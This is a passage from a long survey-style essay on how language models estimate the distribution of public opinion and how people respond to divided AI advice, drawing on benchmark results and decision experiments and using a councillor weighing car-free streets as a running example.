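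None of these benchmarks measured whether anyone made a better decision. OvertonBench asked participants how well an answer represented a view they already held, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* asked whether they approved of it, trusted the model and would use it again. But a councillor deciding on car-free streets mainly needs to understand the views she doesn't hold. An answer that showed her an objection she had overlooked could get the same high score as one that only gave her more to read and didn't affect her vote.

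## Measurements of how well models report the distribution of views

An answer that covers every view on car-free streets doesn't show what share of residents hold each one. If nobody has run a survey, a designer may ask a language model to estimate those shares. Researchers test such estimates on questions that pollsters have already asked large samples of people.

### Three ways to get shares from a model

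A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If a survey question has options A, B and C, a researcher can ask the model to reply with one letter, then read the probabilities of the three letters.

The researcher can instead sample repeatedly, either by asking for an answer many times or by having the model write a string of 30 simulated answers. The result depends partly on chance. If people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent across three answers and a model imitated them perfectly, five draws would still differ from the true shares by a total variation distance of about 0.25 on average, and 30 draws by about 0.10.

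The simplest method is to ask the model to state the shares, for example as "A: 50%, B: 30%, C: 20%".

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) first compared the methods on a biased coin. The prompt gave the model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities were often far from the probability it had been given, while the probabilities it stated and the strings of 30 flips it wrote came much closer.

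Five models then estimated how groups such as Democrats, or the people of a given country, had answered questions from US opinion polls, international surveys and a new survey about which books people would like to read. The table gives the average total variation distance between their estimates and the true shares, where lower is better.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
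| Stated shares | 0.229 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| String of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | – | 0.495 |

The token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated shares because of these results.

Even the best distance in the table is large. With an error of that size, a system could report 60, 25 and 15 per cent for the three policies on car-free streets when the true shares are 37, 48 and 15, and the councillor would be wrong about which policy is most popular. Meister and colleagues also calculated the distance for 30 random draws from the true shares and got 0.115. An ideal random sample of 30 people would therefore have been about twice as accurate as the best model, which did roughly as well as a sample of eight.

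On the two US datasets, crowd workers' estimates of the shares were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues don't find this comparison encouraging, because people are known to misjudge what the other political side thinks, and nobody would accept a survey based on such guesses.

Some of the errors looked like stereotypes. When the models answered as Democrats, they gave a 25 per cent chance that a person was very likely to read a given book, but only 12 per cent of real Democrats were. Showing a model the group's true answers to five similar questions reduced this error considerably.

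### What the alignment score rewards

Many survey questions have ordered options, such as "a lot", "some" and "not much". Mistaking "a lot" for "some" is a smaller error than mistaking it for "not much", but total variation distance treats the two alike. The alignment score takes the order into account by comparing cumulative shares. For $n$ options, with model shares $m_j$ and human shares $h_j$, it is

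$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\sum_{j \le k} m_j - \sum_{j \le k} h_j\right|$$

A perfect report scores 1. Suppose people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so their cumulative shares are 0.50, 0.80 and 1. A model that reports 80, 15 and 5 per cent has cumulative shares of 0.80, 0.95 and 1. The gaps are 0.30, 0.15 and 0, which add up to 0.45. Dividing by 2 gives 0.225, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.775.

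| Report | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| 80, 15, 5 | 0.775 |
| Everything on the first option | 0.65 |
| Equal shares | 0.85 |
| Everything on the last option | 0.35 |

A model that puts everything on the first option still gets almost two thirds of the maximum score, although half the people chose something else. Most of them chose the neighbouring option, so the penalty for missing them is small. A report that gives every option an equal share scores higher than both this one and the 80, 15, 5 report, although it contains no information about the question and doesn't show that one view leads. A score of 0.85 may therefore mean very little unless the researcher also gives the score for equal shares.

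A model can score well for a country partly because opinion there is evenly spread. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, to estimate the share of people holding each view, and scored its estimates against the World Values Survey in 66 countries and regions. Mongolia had the second-highest score, 0.888, close to the United States at 0.892, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Assigning every view an equal share would have scored 0.863 for Mongolia and 0.800 for the United States. The model improved on equal shares by only 0.025 for Mongolia, compared with 0.092 for the United States. For Myanmar, where it scored 0.767, the improvement was 0.017. By this measure, the model's estimates showed about as little knowledge of opinion in Mongolia as in Myanmar, despite the large difference in their scores.

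### The shares a model states and the answers it gives

Liu and colleagues mainly asked whether a model's stated shares agree with the answers it gives. They had three open models predict the views of a particular country, both by stating the share of people who would choose each option and by answering as a typical person from that country. On 37 per cent of the World Values Survey questions, the option with the largest stated share differed from the one with the highest token probability in the model's answer. For example, a model might state that most people in a country consider religion "rather important" but choose "very important" when answering as a typical person from that country.

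Neither method was clearly better at identifying the most popular answer, but they differed in how widely they spread the shares. On a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means all options are equally popular, human opinion averaged 0.77. The models' stated shares averaged 0.83 to 0.87, and their token probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51. Stated shares therefore tended to make the public look more divided than it was, and token probabilities made it look much more united.

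Asking one agent to estimate what share of a city's residents holds each view takes less compute than telling each of five agents to answer as a typical resident, and is probably more accurate. The five agents will tend to give the model's most likely answer and may all agree when the residents don't.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with weights chosen to keep the model's most likely answer ranked first. They tested it with six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the three datasets used by Meister and colleagues. The average's top option matched the model's own answer 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.6 per cent for stated shares alone, but its distance from human opinion was greater, at 0.338 compared with 0.288.

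The blend makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how simulated respondents will behave. It is slightly worse than the stated shares for a councillor, who wants to know what residents think and gains nothing from a report that matches the model's own answers.

It corrected some of the odd country rankings. For OLMo, for example, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth. But Myanmar, Egypt, Libya and Iraq stayed at the bottom for all six models.

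### Correction with a few survey results

If a model's errors follow a pattern, researchers could use real survey results to correct them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested this with 15 models and 92 questions about health, politics and values. They fitted a regression that predicts an option's true share from the share a model gives it. They applied it to each option separately, then rescaled the results to add up to 100 per cent.

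Suppose the true share is usually about 55 per cent when this model reports 80, 30 when it reports 15, and 15 when it reports 5. The regression, fitted to this pattern, would correct the report of 80, 15 and 5 to 55, 30 and 15, raising the alignment score in the earlier example from 0.775 to 0.95.

Correction improved alignment in 94.8 per cent of the combinations of model, survey and method, by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. One to ten survey results were usually enough, each being one group's full set of shares on one question. But most of the gain came from improving the weaker methods. When the prompt gave no information about the group, the average score for the five main models rose from 64.0 to 84.6 with repeated sampling, but only from 80.1 to 85.1 with stated shares.

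Part of the gain may have come from discarding the models' figures rather than correcting them. On the World Values Survey, the shares stated by Claude, Llama and Mistral models scored 75.2, 64.6 and 72.8 before correction, and all three scored exactly 80.3 afterwards. The three models' corrected scores also matched within each income group. The most likely explanation is that the regression ignored the models' figures and gave every option the same share. That would raise an overconfident model's score but remove any information its figures held about the question. It could also help explain why the correction needed so few survey results.

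The same doubt applies to the tests on new data. Kambhatla and colleagues fitted the regression on two of the surveys at a time and applied it to the third. Corrected shares were better than uncorrected ones in 92.8 per cent of cases for the US political questions, 90.6 per cent for the World Values Survey and 85.5 per cent for the health survey. This is good evidence that the models' overconfidence carries over from one survey to another. Showing that the regression preserves real knowledge of opinion would require comparing the corrected shares with equal shares for every answer.

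The lowest-scoring groups differed by survey. On the health questions, stated shares scored an average of 69.7 for Central Africa and 73.3 for South America, compared with 86.3 for Western Europe. On US politics, the lowest score was 76.8, for people who called themselves very conservative, against 83.9 for moderates. Correction raised the score for Central Africa to 81.1 but lowered it for Australia and New Zealand from 85.6 to 82.6. A correction fitted to everyone can therefore make the report worse for a group that the model already described well.

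These comparisons use only four to six test examples per group, and the ranking of the groups varies by model. Claude 3.5 scored higher for Central Africa (85.5) than for Northern Europe (82.8). A designer therefore can't assume that different models describe the same groups badly.

### Open-ended questions

A list of options shows the model which views exist. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested models without such a list, using questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name something. When asked what people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards.

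Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, on the shares for some of the questions and tested it on others. Software grouped the model's answers by meaning before comparing them with the human ones. The average total variation distance fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. The proportion of questions on which the model produced none of the human answers fell from about 30 per cent to about 20 per cent. Similar training worked better on multiple-choice questions about politics and society. On unseen questions of this kind, it cut the distance used in the alignment score from 0.22 to 0.13. Training on one political topic also improved the results on nearly every other topic.

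The training had side effects. After learning from *Family Feud*, the model left about one in three short stories unfinished and told jokes without the punchline. After learning from the opinion polls, it did worse on a test of general knowledge. A designer who wants accurate shares may therefore be better off using a separate model to estimate them.

Larger models also miss many of the answers that people give. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* compares five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with people on three creative tasks, including new uses for everyday objects and Harry Potter fan fiction. On average, between 35 and 47 per cent of the human responses, depending on the task, were similar to a model's output. About 89 per cent were similar to a response from a second, equally large sample of people.

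The models fell furthest behind the human sample on unusual responses. Each additional model's outputs added less coverage, and the combined pool still covered less than the human sample. These tasks ask for ideas rather than opinions, but if the same pattern holds for opinions, a panel of different models would tend to omit the rarest views, and correcting the shares of the listed views could not restore the missing ones.

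### When annotators disagree

Developers who train classifiers have usually treated disagreement among labelers as noise and, like developers of reward models, often keep only the majority's label for each example. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this lets the largest group decide for everyone on questions such as whether an online comment is toxic. It adds that reporting a 60 to 40 split is not enough, because a moderator also needs to know who is on each side.

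The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The user then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally between four ethnic groups. The software draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and repeats this with new draws to reach a verdict. It displays each juror's predicted vote and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result.

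Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries for this task. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries reflecting the dataset's mix of annotators would have had, and the verdict changed on 14 per cent of comments. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

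The choice of jury therefore decided about one comment in seven. This doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because that depends on whose views ought to count. The jurors are still predictions from a single model, which could be wrong about several of them in the same way. A moderator who sees that 7 of 12 jurors call a comment toxic might mistake this for a vote by 12 people.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) explains that disagreement also undermines the usual test of calibration. The test compares a model's confidence with how often its answer matches the majority's label. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 on every item and a model reports exactly that split. Its top answer always matches the majority's label, so its accuracy is 100 per cent but its confidence is only 60 per cent. The test therefore gives this correct report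 an error of 0.40, and the model could get a perfect score only by reporting that all the annotators agreed.

Baan and colleagues found the same thing with real data, using pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A report of the exact human shares had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the human shares only from 0.26 to 0.22.

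Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance directly for each item, and checking separately whether the model ranks the labels as people do and whether its predictions are as spread out as their answers. To establish what counts as a good score, they also drew 20 of the 100 human labels for each item and measured how closely this sample matched the full set. It matched far more closely than either version of RoBERTa did.

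Later results support their doubts about temperature scaling. In Meister and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the distance from 0.550 to 0.273 for GPT-4's token probabilities, but only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama 3 70B's. Jo found that using one temperature for all questions helped less than training on human shares. Temperature scaling can't change which answer a model ranks first, so it can't correct a model that is wrong about which view is most common.

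Where there is an answer key, a system's stated confidence can still be checked against how often it is right. Jiang tested DiscoUQ this way on exam questions, where a stated 80 per cent should mean that the system is right 80 per cent of the time. On a question of values, 80 per cent can only mean that 80 per cent of some group holds the view.

### Why the votes of several copies are not a poll

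A vote among copies of one model measures how often that model gives each answer to a particular prompt at particular settings. Suppose a model answers yes with probability 0.8 to a yes-or-no question about car-free streets. As a designer adds copies, the share of yes votes settles near 80 per cent.

The share of copies that say yes depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Doubling the temperature from its normal value would reduce the share to 67 per cent, and halving it would raise the share to 94 per cent. At zero, every copy would say yes. Changing the temperature does not affect what residents want or whether car-free streets reduce pollution.

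Checking vote shares against past questions with known answers can still make them useful evidence of the truth, and checking them against past survey results could make them useful evidence of public opinion. The two methods could give very different figures for the same vote. For example, copies of one model may agree on a fact that most people get wrong, or on a policy that divides the public evenly.

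Replacing the copies with models from different companies would make their errors less alike, but it wouldn't turn the panel into a sample of residents.

### What a calibrated report needs

A report of shares should name the population and the date, identify a survey that someone has checked the method against, and give an error range. For the car-free streets, it might read:

> A language model estimated that, in June 2026, 60 per cent of adults living in the city favoured broad expansion, 25 per cent favoured expansion with exemptions, and 15 per cent favoured keeping current access. On 40 questions from the city's 2025 residents' survey, nine in ten of the model's figures were within 14 percentage points of the survey result.

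The councillor can see that broad expansion is probably the most popular policy, because 60 and 25 per cent are far enough apart. She can also see that the opponents could be anywhere from almost nobody to more than a quarter of the city, so she shouldn't rely on the 15 per cent figure. She couldn't have learned either of these things from the percentages alone.

The error range has to come from comparisons with real surveys, on questions that nobody used to correct the model. Repeated runs can't provide it, because a model can consistently give the same wrong estimate. Kambhatla and colleagues asked for stated shares three times and found little variation between runs, although the average was often far from the survey result.

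The check should also cover any groups that the report describes, since a method can be right about the total and wrong about each group. The report should leave out any group for which nobody has measured the error. The survey's date matters because opinions change, and Kambhatla and colleagues warn that a correction fitted to an old survey may need refitting when new results arrive. The survey's margin of error also limits how precisely anyone can check the model.

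The most recent model in these studies was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and newer models may do better. But a city that can survey a random sample of even 100 residents can estimate the share holding each view to within about 10 percentage points without a model. A model's estimates are more useful for questions that come up too often or too suddenly for a survey, provided that earlier surveys on similar questions show how far off the estimates tend to be.

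## Experiments with people who receive divided advice

People who see how a panel of AI agents split may misread the split or put off the decision, whereas a perfectly rational councillor could only gain from seeing it, because she could ignore it. Researchers have therefore shown people conflicting advice and recorded what they decided. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, so that researchers can measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

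### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers on 348 online workers, mostly in Asia. Each participant used short profiles to predict one of three things: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. In each of 50 cases, the participant made a prediction, read the advice and then made a final prediction.

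In the main study, 260 participants had one, three or five advisers. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of questions about their features, and each was right in 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction. Participants read the advisers' predictions and explanations one adviser at a time, so they saw the explanation for any dissenting prediction.

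Before they saw any advice, participants were right in 64 per cent of cases. On the income task, accuracy after advice was 73.7 per cent with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68 per cent with three advisers and 64 per cent with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy on the recidivism task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. In a second study, the other 88 participants had three advisers with names, faces and a conversational tone. These features made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the advice.

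The gain from three advisers may have nothing to do with seeing them disagree, because the majority of three is usually more accurate than a single adviser. No group of participants received only the majority's answer for comparison. If the advisers had erred independently, a participant who always followed the majority would have been right 78.4 per cent of the time, above the 73.7 per cent that participants achieved on income. The trees all learned from the same 500 cases, so their majority was probably less accurate than that. Even so, a single consensus answer might have helped participants as much as three separate opinions did.

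Tsuchiya and Baba also compared unanimous panels with divided ones. On income, participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to a correct majority 90 per cent of the time if all three advisers agreed, and 46 per cent if they split 2 to 1. But agreement also made participants more likely to abandon a correct first answer when the majority was wrong. They switched to a wrong answer 79 per cent of the time if the panel was unanimous, and 40 per cent if it was divided.

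| Task | Vote | Switched to a correct majority | Switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 to 0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income | 2 to 1 | 46% | 40% |
| Recidivism | 3 to 0 | 54% | 58% |
| Recidivism | 2 to 1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 3 to 0 | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | 2 to 1 | 37% | 35% |

Participants followed a unanimous panel much more often than a divided one, but in each row they followed wrong majorities about as often as correct ones. Reading each adviser's reasons doesn't seem to have helped them much in spotting the errors. These rates are averages over about 30 people per task, some of whom probably had few cases of a given kind, so the smaller differences mean little.

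Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as over-reliance, but someone who made perfect use of the votes might have switched even more often. Suppose a person is right 64 per cent of the time, and three independent advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, all contradict them. The probability that the advisers are right is then about 88 per cent. The person should switch every time, even though this means giving up a correct answer in about one case in eight. If the advisers split 2 to 1 against the person, the probability that the majority is right is only 57 per cent, and switching makes little difference. By this standard, participants were right to give a unanimous panel more weight, and on recidivism and dating they may have given it too little. The advisers in the experiment were not really independent, so the ideal response would have been somewhat more cautious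 than this calculation suggests.

Participants' accuracy rose on all three tasks after they read advice from a panel of five that split 4 to 1. After a 3 to 2 split, their accuracy did not change significantly on any task, and they became less confident on the income and recidivism tasks.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to hesitation and confusion over a near-even split. Some participants wrote that disagreement confused them, but average confusion ratings did not differ significantly between one, three and five advisers. The questionnaire covered all 50 cases together, so it could have missed confusion over the close votes. Another possible explanation is that a 3 to 2 majority is no more reliable than a single adviser, in which case lower confidence is sensible.

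### Taking one recommendation apart

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people respond differently to a recommendation when they also see the separate assessments behind it. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from photographs, from technical specifications and from both together. Everyone saw the overall assessment, which used both. Half the participants also saw the other two, and half of each group received explanations.

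Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall assessment was right in 75 per cent of cases, whether or not the photographs and the specifications had led to the same conclusion.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall assessment | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate assessments | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
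| Overall assessment, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall and separate assessments, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

The rise from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent required both the separate assessments and the explanations. Averaged over people with and without explanations, the separate assessments added 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Explanations added about 3 points, which was narrowly significant.

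People who saw everything followed correct advice more often than those who saw only the overall assessment (77 per cent compared with 68), but they also followed wrong advice more often (65 per cent compared with 56). The gap between the rates for correct and wrong advice was 12 points in one group and 13 in the other. So seeing everything made people accept the advice more often but no better at telling good advice from bad, and their accuracy rose because the advice was usually good. Someone who always accepted it would have been right in 75 per cent of cases, more often than any of the four groups.

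Most of the change came from cases where the two separate assessments agreed. In these cases, people who saw the assessments followed correct advice more often (80.0 per cent, up from 70.8 per cent) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5 per cent). When the assessments conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. People overrode wrong advice in 46.2 per cent of these cases without seeing the assessments and in 46.7 per cent after seeing them.

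In every 100 cases of agreement, displaying the agreement led people to accept about 7 more correct assessments and 3 more wrong ones. That is a net gain if accepting a wrong assessment is as serious as rejecting a correct one. It is a net loss if accepting a wrong assessment is more than about 2.2 times as serious, as it easily could be for a doctor or a pharmacist.

Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative in this experiment. Agreement is a sign of accuracy in many systems, and participants got no feedback on their decisions that could have taught them otherwise. The results therefore show that people take agreement as evidence without checking that it is, but not that they would ignore a conflict that did predict errors. The separate assessments also came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so agreement among a panel of identical agents may reassure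 users just as easily.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, which would stop agreement from persuading people. But users who learned this rule might infer agreement whenever no assessments appeared, and the effect could return. The display also changed almost nothing in conflicting cases, so showing it only then would have achieved little in this experiment. Two of their other suggestions seem more promising, and a minority report could follow both. It could tell users how much less reliable the system is when its parts conflict, and it could explain why they conflict instead of giving each side's case separately.

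### A second opinion on every case

In other experiments, visible disagreement did change decisions, mainly by making people less willing to follow the first adviser. In three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. All 428 participants in the first experiment saw the predictions of an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, and some also saw another person's judgement of every review.

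People who saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the model's errors but rejected more of its correct predictions. Both effects were largest when the second opinion often disagreed with the model. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer to decide and were more confident in the decisions they got right.

A large fall in over-reliance can leave accuracy unchanged because a good adviser is right much more often than it is wrong. This model was right three times as often, so a 9-point fall in the rate at which people accepted its errors would only offset a 3-point rise in the rate at which they rejected its correct predictions.

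The second adviser may also object mostly to correct advice. Suppose an AI is right 75 per cent of the time and a second adviser 60 per cent, with independent errors. They will disagree in 45 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 30 of those. Lu and colleagues think frequent objections to correct predictions were a main reason second opinions did not help more. An AI panel would have the same problem if its dissenters were usually wrong.

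In their second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. The results were similar whether they told participants that the opinion came from a person or from another AI model. In the third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions without rejecting more of its correct ones, but only if the second adviser agreed with the model fairly often.

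Similarly, a system could give the consensus answer first and let the user choose whether to open the minority report. In the third experiment, the option to ask for a second opinion did not increase decision time, whereas a compulsory second opinion did in the first. However, the people who most readily accept wrong answers may be the least likely to open the minority report.

The second opinions in these experiments were bare verdicts. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, also gave people the dissenter's evidence. They asked 178 participants to decide whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, with help from an AI model that was wrong about 8 of them. There were four groups:

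- The first saw only the model's predictions.
- The second also saw the words in the review that supported each prediction.
- The third saw all of this, plus a second model's opposing prediction and the words that supported it.
- The fourth saw words for and against each prediction, but all from the first model.

People in the third group accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than those in the second, but their accuracy did not change significantly, so they probably also rejected more correct predictions. With 8 wrong predictions and 12 correct ones, a 2-point rise in the rejection rate for correct predictions cancels the accuracy gained from a 3-point fall in the acceptance rate for wrong ones. The third group also reported the least trust in the AI.

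The third group also accepted fewer wrong predictions than the fourth, although both saw evidence on each side. An objection may therefore have more effect coming from a separate adviser than as a caveat in the first adviser's answer. If so, a synthesiser that turns an agent's dissent into a caveat could weaken the dissent even if its content is kept. But the third group also saw an explicit opposing verdict, which might equally explain the difference.

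Reingold and colleagues used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, so participants always saw dissent and could not use it to tell which predictions were doubtful. A minority report that appears only in some cases could be a better warning.

### Devil's advocates for groups that use AI

Committees and medical teams often discuss AI advice before they act on it, and a second AI can take part in the discussion. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave groups an AI model's recommendations and asked them to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They had deliberately trained the model on unrepresentative data, and it was right 66 per cent of the time overall but only 48 per cent of the time for Black defendants with few earlier offences.

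In some groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as devil's advocate. It argued against either the model's recommendation or the majority of the group. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Groups made significantly better use of the model's advice when the chatbot challenged that advice and replied throughout. But they improved mainly on the kinds of defendants in the model's training data, not on those for whom the model was least reliable. A chatbot that challenged the group's majority had no significant effect on how well the group used the advice.

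The people who used the chatbot that produced the best group decisions rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A company that judged such a feature by user satisfaction might well remove it. Participants did not generally find the task much more work with a devil's advocate.

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a chatbot instructed to object would avoid two problems with giving a colleague that role. People who argue for a view they don't hold can be unconvincing, and they may worry about their standing in the group. The chatbot clearly avoids the second problem, but it is still an assigned dissenter, and Nemeth's experiments found assigned dissent less useful than sincere dissent.

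In a later experiment, an AI facilitator had a larger effect on whether groups reached the right answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 138 groups of three that had to choose the best job candidate in a hidden-profile task. With no help, 32.6 per cent of the groups agreed on the best candidate. With a facilitator that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate, 56.5 per cent did, even though the facilitator did not have the correct answer.

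The facilitator did all three jobs, so we can't tell how much its objections contributed. Its success may also depend on people having something to add, since an objection can prompt a colleague to mention a decisive fact. A councillor who reads a minority report alone would not get that help.

People may not think that using an AI to raise objections is worth the effort. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But another thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to save energy and decide without the AI.

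### Why people dislike conflicting sources

Readers may object to disagreement itself, apart from the uncertainty it reveals. Two forecasters might both estimate the chance of a flood at 20 to 60 per cent, or one might say 20 per cent and the other 60. The range is the same in both cases, but in the second the forecasters contradict each other.

In experiments published in 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people generally preferred sources that agreed on a vague message to equally believable sources that conflicted, a preference he called "conflict aversion". It was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people were almost evenly divided when the outcome was bad. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible.

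Laure Cabantous found a similar preference among professionals when she asked 78 French actuaries, in a 2007 study, what premium they would charge to insure various risks. They charged the most when experts disagreed about the probability of a loss, less when experts agreed on an imprecise range, and the least when the probability was precise. In later work with American insurers, she and her colleagues found that disagreement again led to higher premiums than an agreed range for floods and hurricanes, but to lower ones for fires.

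Presenting the agents' disagreement as an agreed range, such as "between 10 and 90 per cent", hides the conflict much as an average does, though these results suggest that users might find it more credible. Explaining more clearly why the agents disagree might reduce users' discomfort without hiding the disagreement.

Conflict between attractive options can also lead people to put off a decision. In a 1992 experiment, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine that a shop was selling a popular CD player at a bargain price for one day. About a third said they would wait and learn more before buying. When the shop also had a better model on sale at a good price, nearly half said they would wait.

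That experiment concerned competing products, so it only suggests how people might respond to competing advisers. Delay is also not always a mistake. If a 3 to 2 vote leads a pharmacist to look up the interaction before dispensing the drugs, reporting the split was useful. The report merely leaves her to resolve the disagreement if she has no way to check and the patient goes without treatment while she hesitates.

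Users' opinions don't clearly favour either one answer or several. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants rated the usefulness of one, three and five advisers, and the ratings did not differ significantly. In the tests of balanced answers on contested political issues, people approved of hearing both sides almost as much as hearing only their own. Neither result shows what people want when they have to act on the answer. People can also be least satisfied with the help that benefits them most, as happened in the groups that used Chiang and colleagues' chatbot.

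### When a small minority gets equal space

A minority report from one agent in fifteen may take up as much space as the majority's case. Journalists have a similar problem when they quote one scientist on each side of a question on which nearly all agree. The usual remedy is to state how many people take each side, and Sorensen and colleagues propose something similar for Overton-style answers.

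The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this remedy in experiments published in 2016. All his participants saw how many experts on a panel favoured each side of several issues, some with a strong consensus and some without. One group also read a comment from an expert on each side. This group perceived less agreement among the experts than participants who saw only the numbers, and distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a consensus. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy on the issues with a strong consensus.

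Stating the numbers therefore does not fully fix false balance. The participants could see the correct count, but two opposing comments still changed their impression of it. A report that prints "14 to 1" above two paragraphs of equal length could have the same effect.

A designer could give each side space in proportion to its votes, as some methods for building slates do. That would make the balance of opinion easier to see, but it could leave too little room for a dissenter with a decisive fact, like the AI radiologist that detected enlarged ventricles in Zhu and colleagues' audit.

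Making the dissent specific may be better than making it short. Readers given a general argument for the other side may imagine a wider controversy, whereas "one agent reads the ventricles as enlarged; check this image" gives them a clear task. An estimate of how often such dissents have been right would also help readers judge the dissent's importance. Koehler's experiments tested neither change.

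### Experts, stakes, values and formats

The main experiments on AI advice used members of the public. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and appraisers, while Tsuchiya and Baba, Lu and colleagues, and Reingold and colleagues recruited participants from online platforms. Experts might make better use of a minority report because they can check its argument. The used-car experiment gives this slight support, since people who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice. However, Cabantous's actuaries disliked conflicting advice even though their work involved probabilities.

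Participants had little at stake in these experiments. Lu and colleagues paid a bonus of at most $1 in their first experiment, and Reingold and colleagues paid $1 to anyone who got more than half the reviews right. A doctor responsible for a patient may read a dissent more carefully, but she may also order an unnecessary test because ignoring a written warning would be hard to defend.

On questions of values, researchers can measure whether people change their opinions but not whether their reliance on advice is appropriate, because there is no answer key. Tsuchiya and Baba cite a study of AI panels on social issues in which people, unlike the participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's own experiment, did not seem to take agreement among the agents as a sign of reliability. They also report that larger panels on such issues can provoke resistance or polarise opinion. A councillor deciding on car-free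 streets may therefore respond to a split differently from someone predicting an income. For her, a better test might be whether she can state the opponents' case accurately or finds a compromise she had overlooked.

These experiments also don't show whether a written minority report works better than a bare vote count. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants read every adviser's reasons and Lu and colleagues' participants saw only a verdict, but the two studies also used different tasks and advisers. A direct test would take one panel's consensus answer and show it to some people on its own, to others with the vote count, to others with a minority report, and to others with an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

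Such a test would need many participants. With 240 people making 16 decisions each, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of 3.7 points between two halves of their sample. If people's results varied as much as in that study, detecting a difference of 2 points between any two formats would take about 410 people per format, or 1,640 across four formats. The researchers would also need to record reading time, because a gain of 2 points may not be worth an extra five minutes on every decision.

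## Records of practice in public institutions and AI products

None of the experiments described so far compared all the formats on a single decision, but governments, courts and central banks have used versions of them for decades. Their records can show how dissenters put their case, who received it and at what stage it was dropped. Nobody could repeat the decisions with a different report, though, so we can't learn from the records what would have happened otherwise. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because after a disaster people look for the dissenter who was right but seldom go back to the dissents that proved wrong. They are therefore weak evidence of how often dissenters are right.

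### The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

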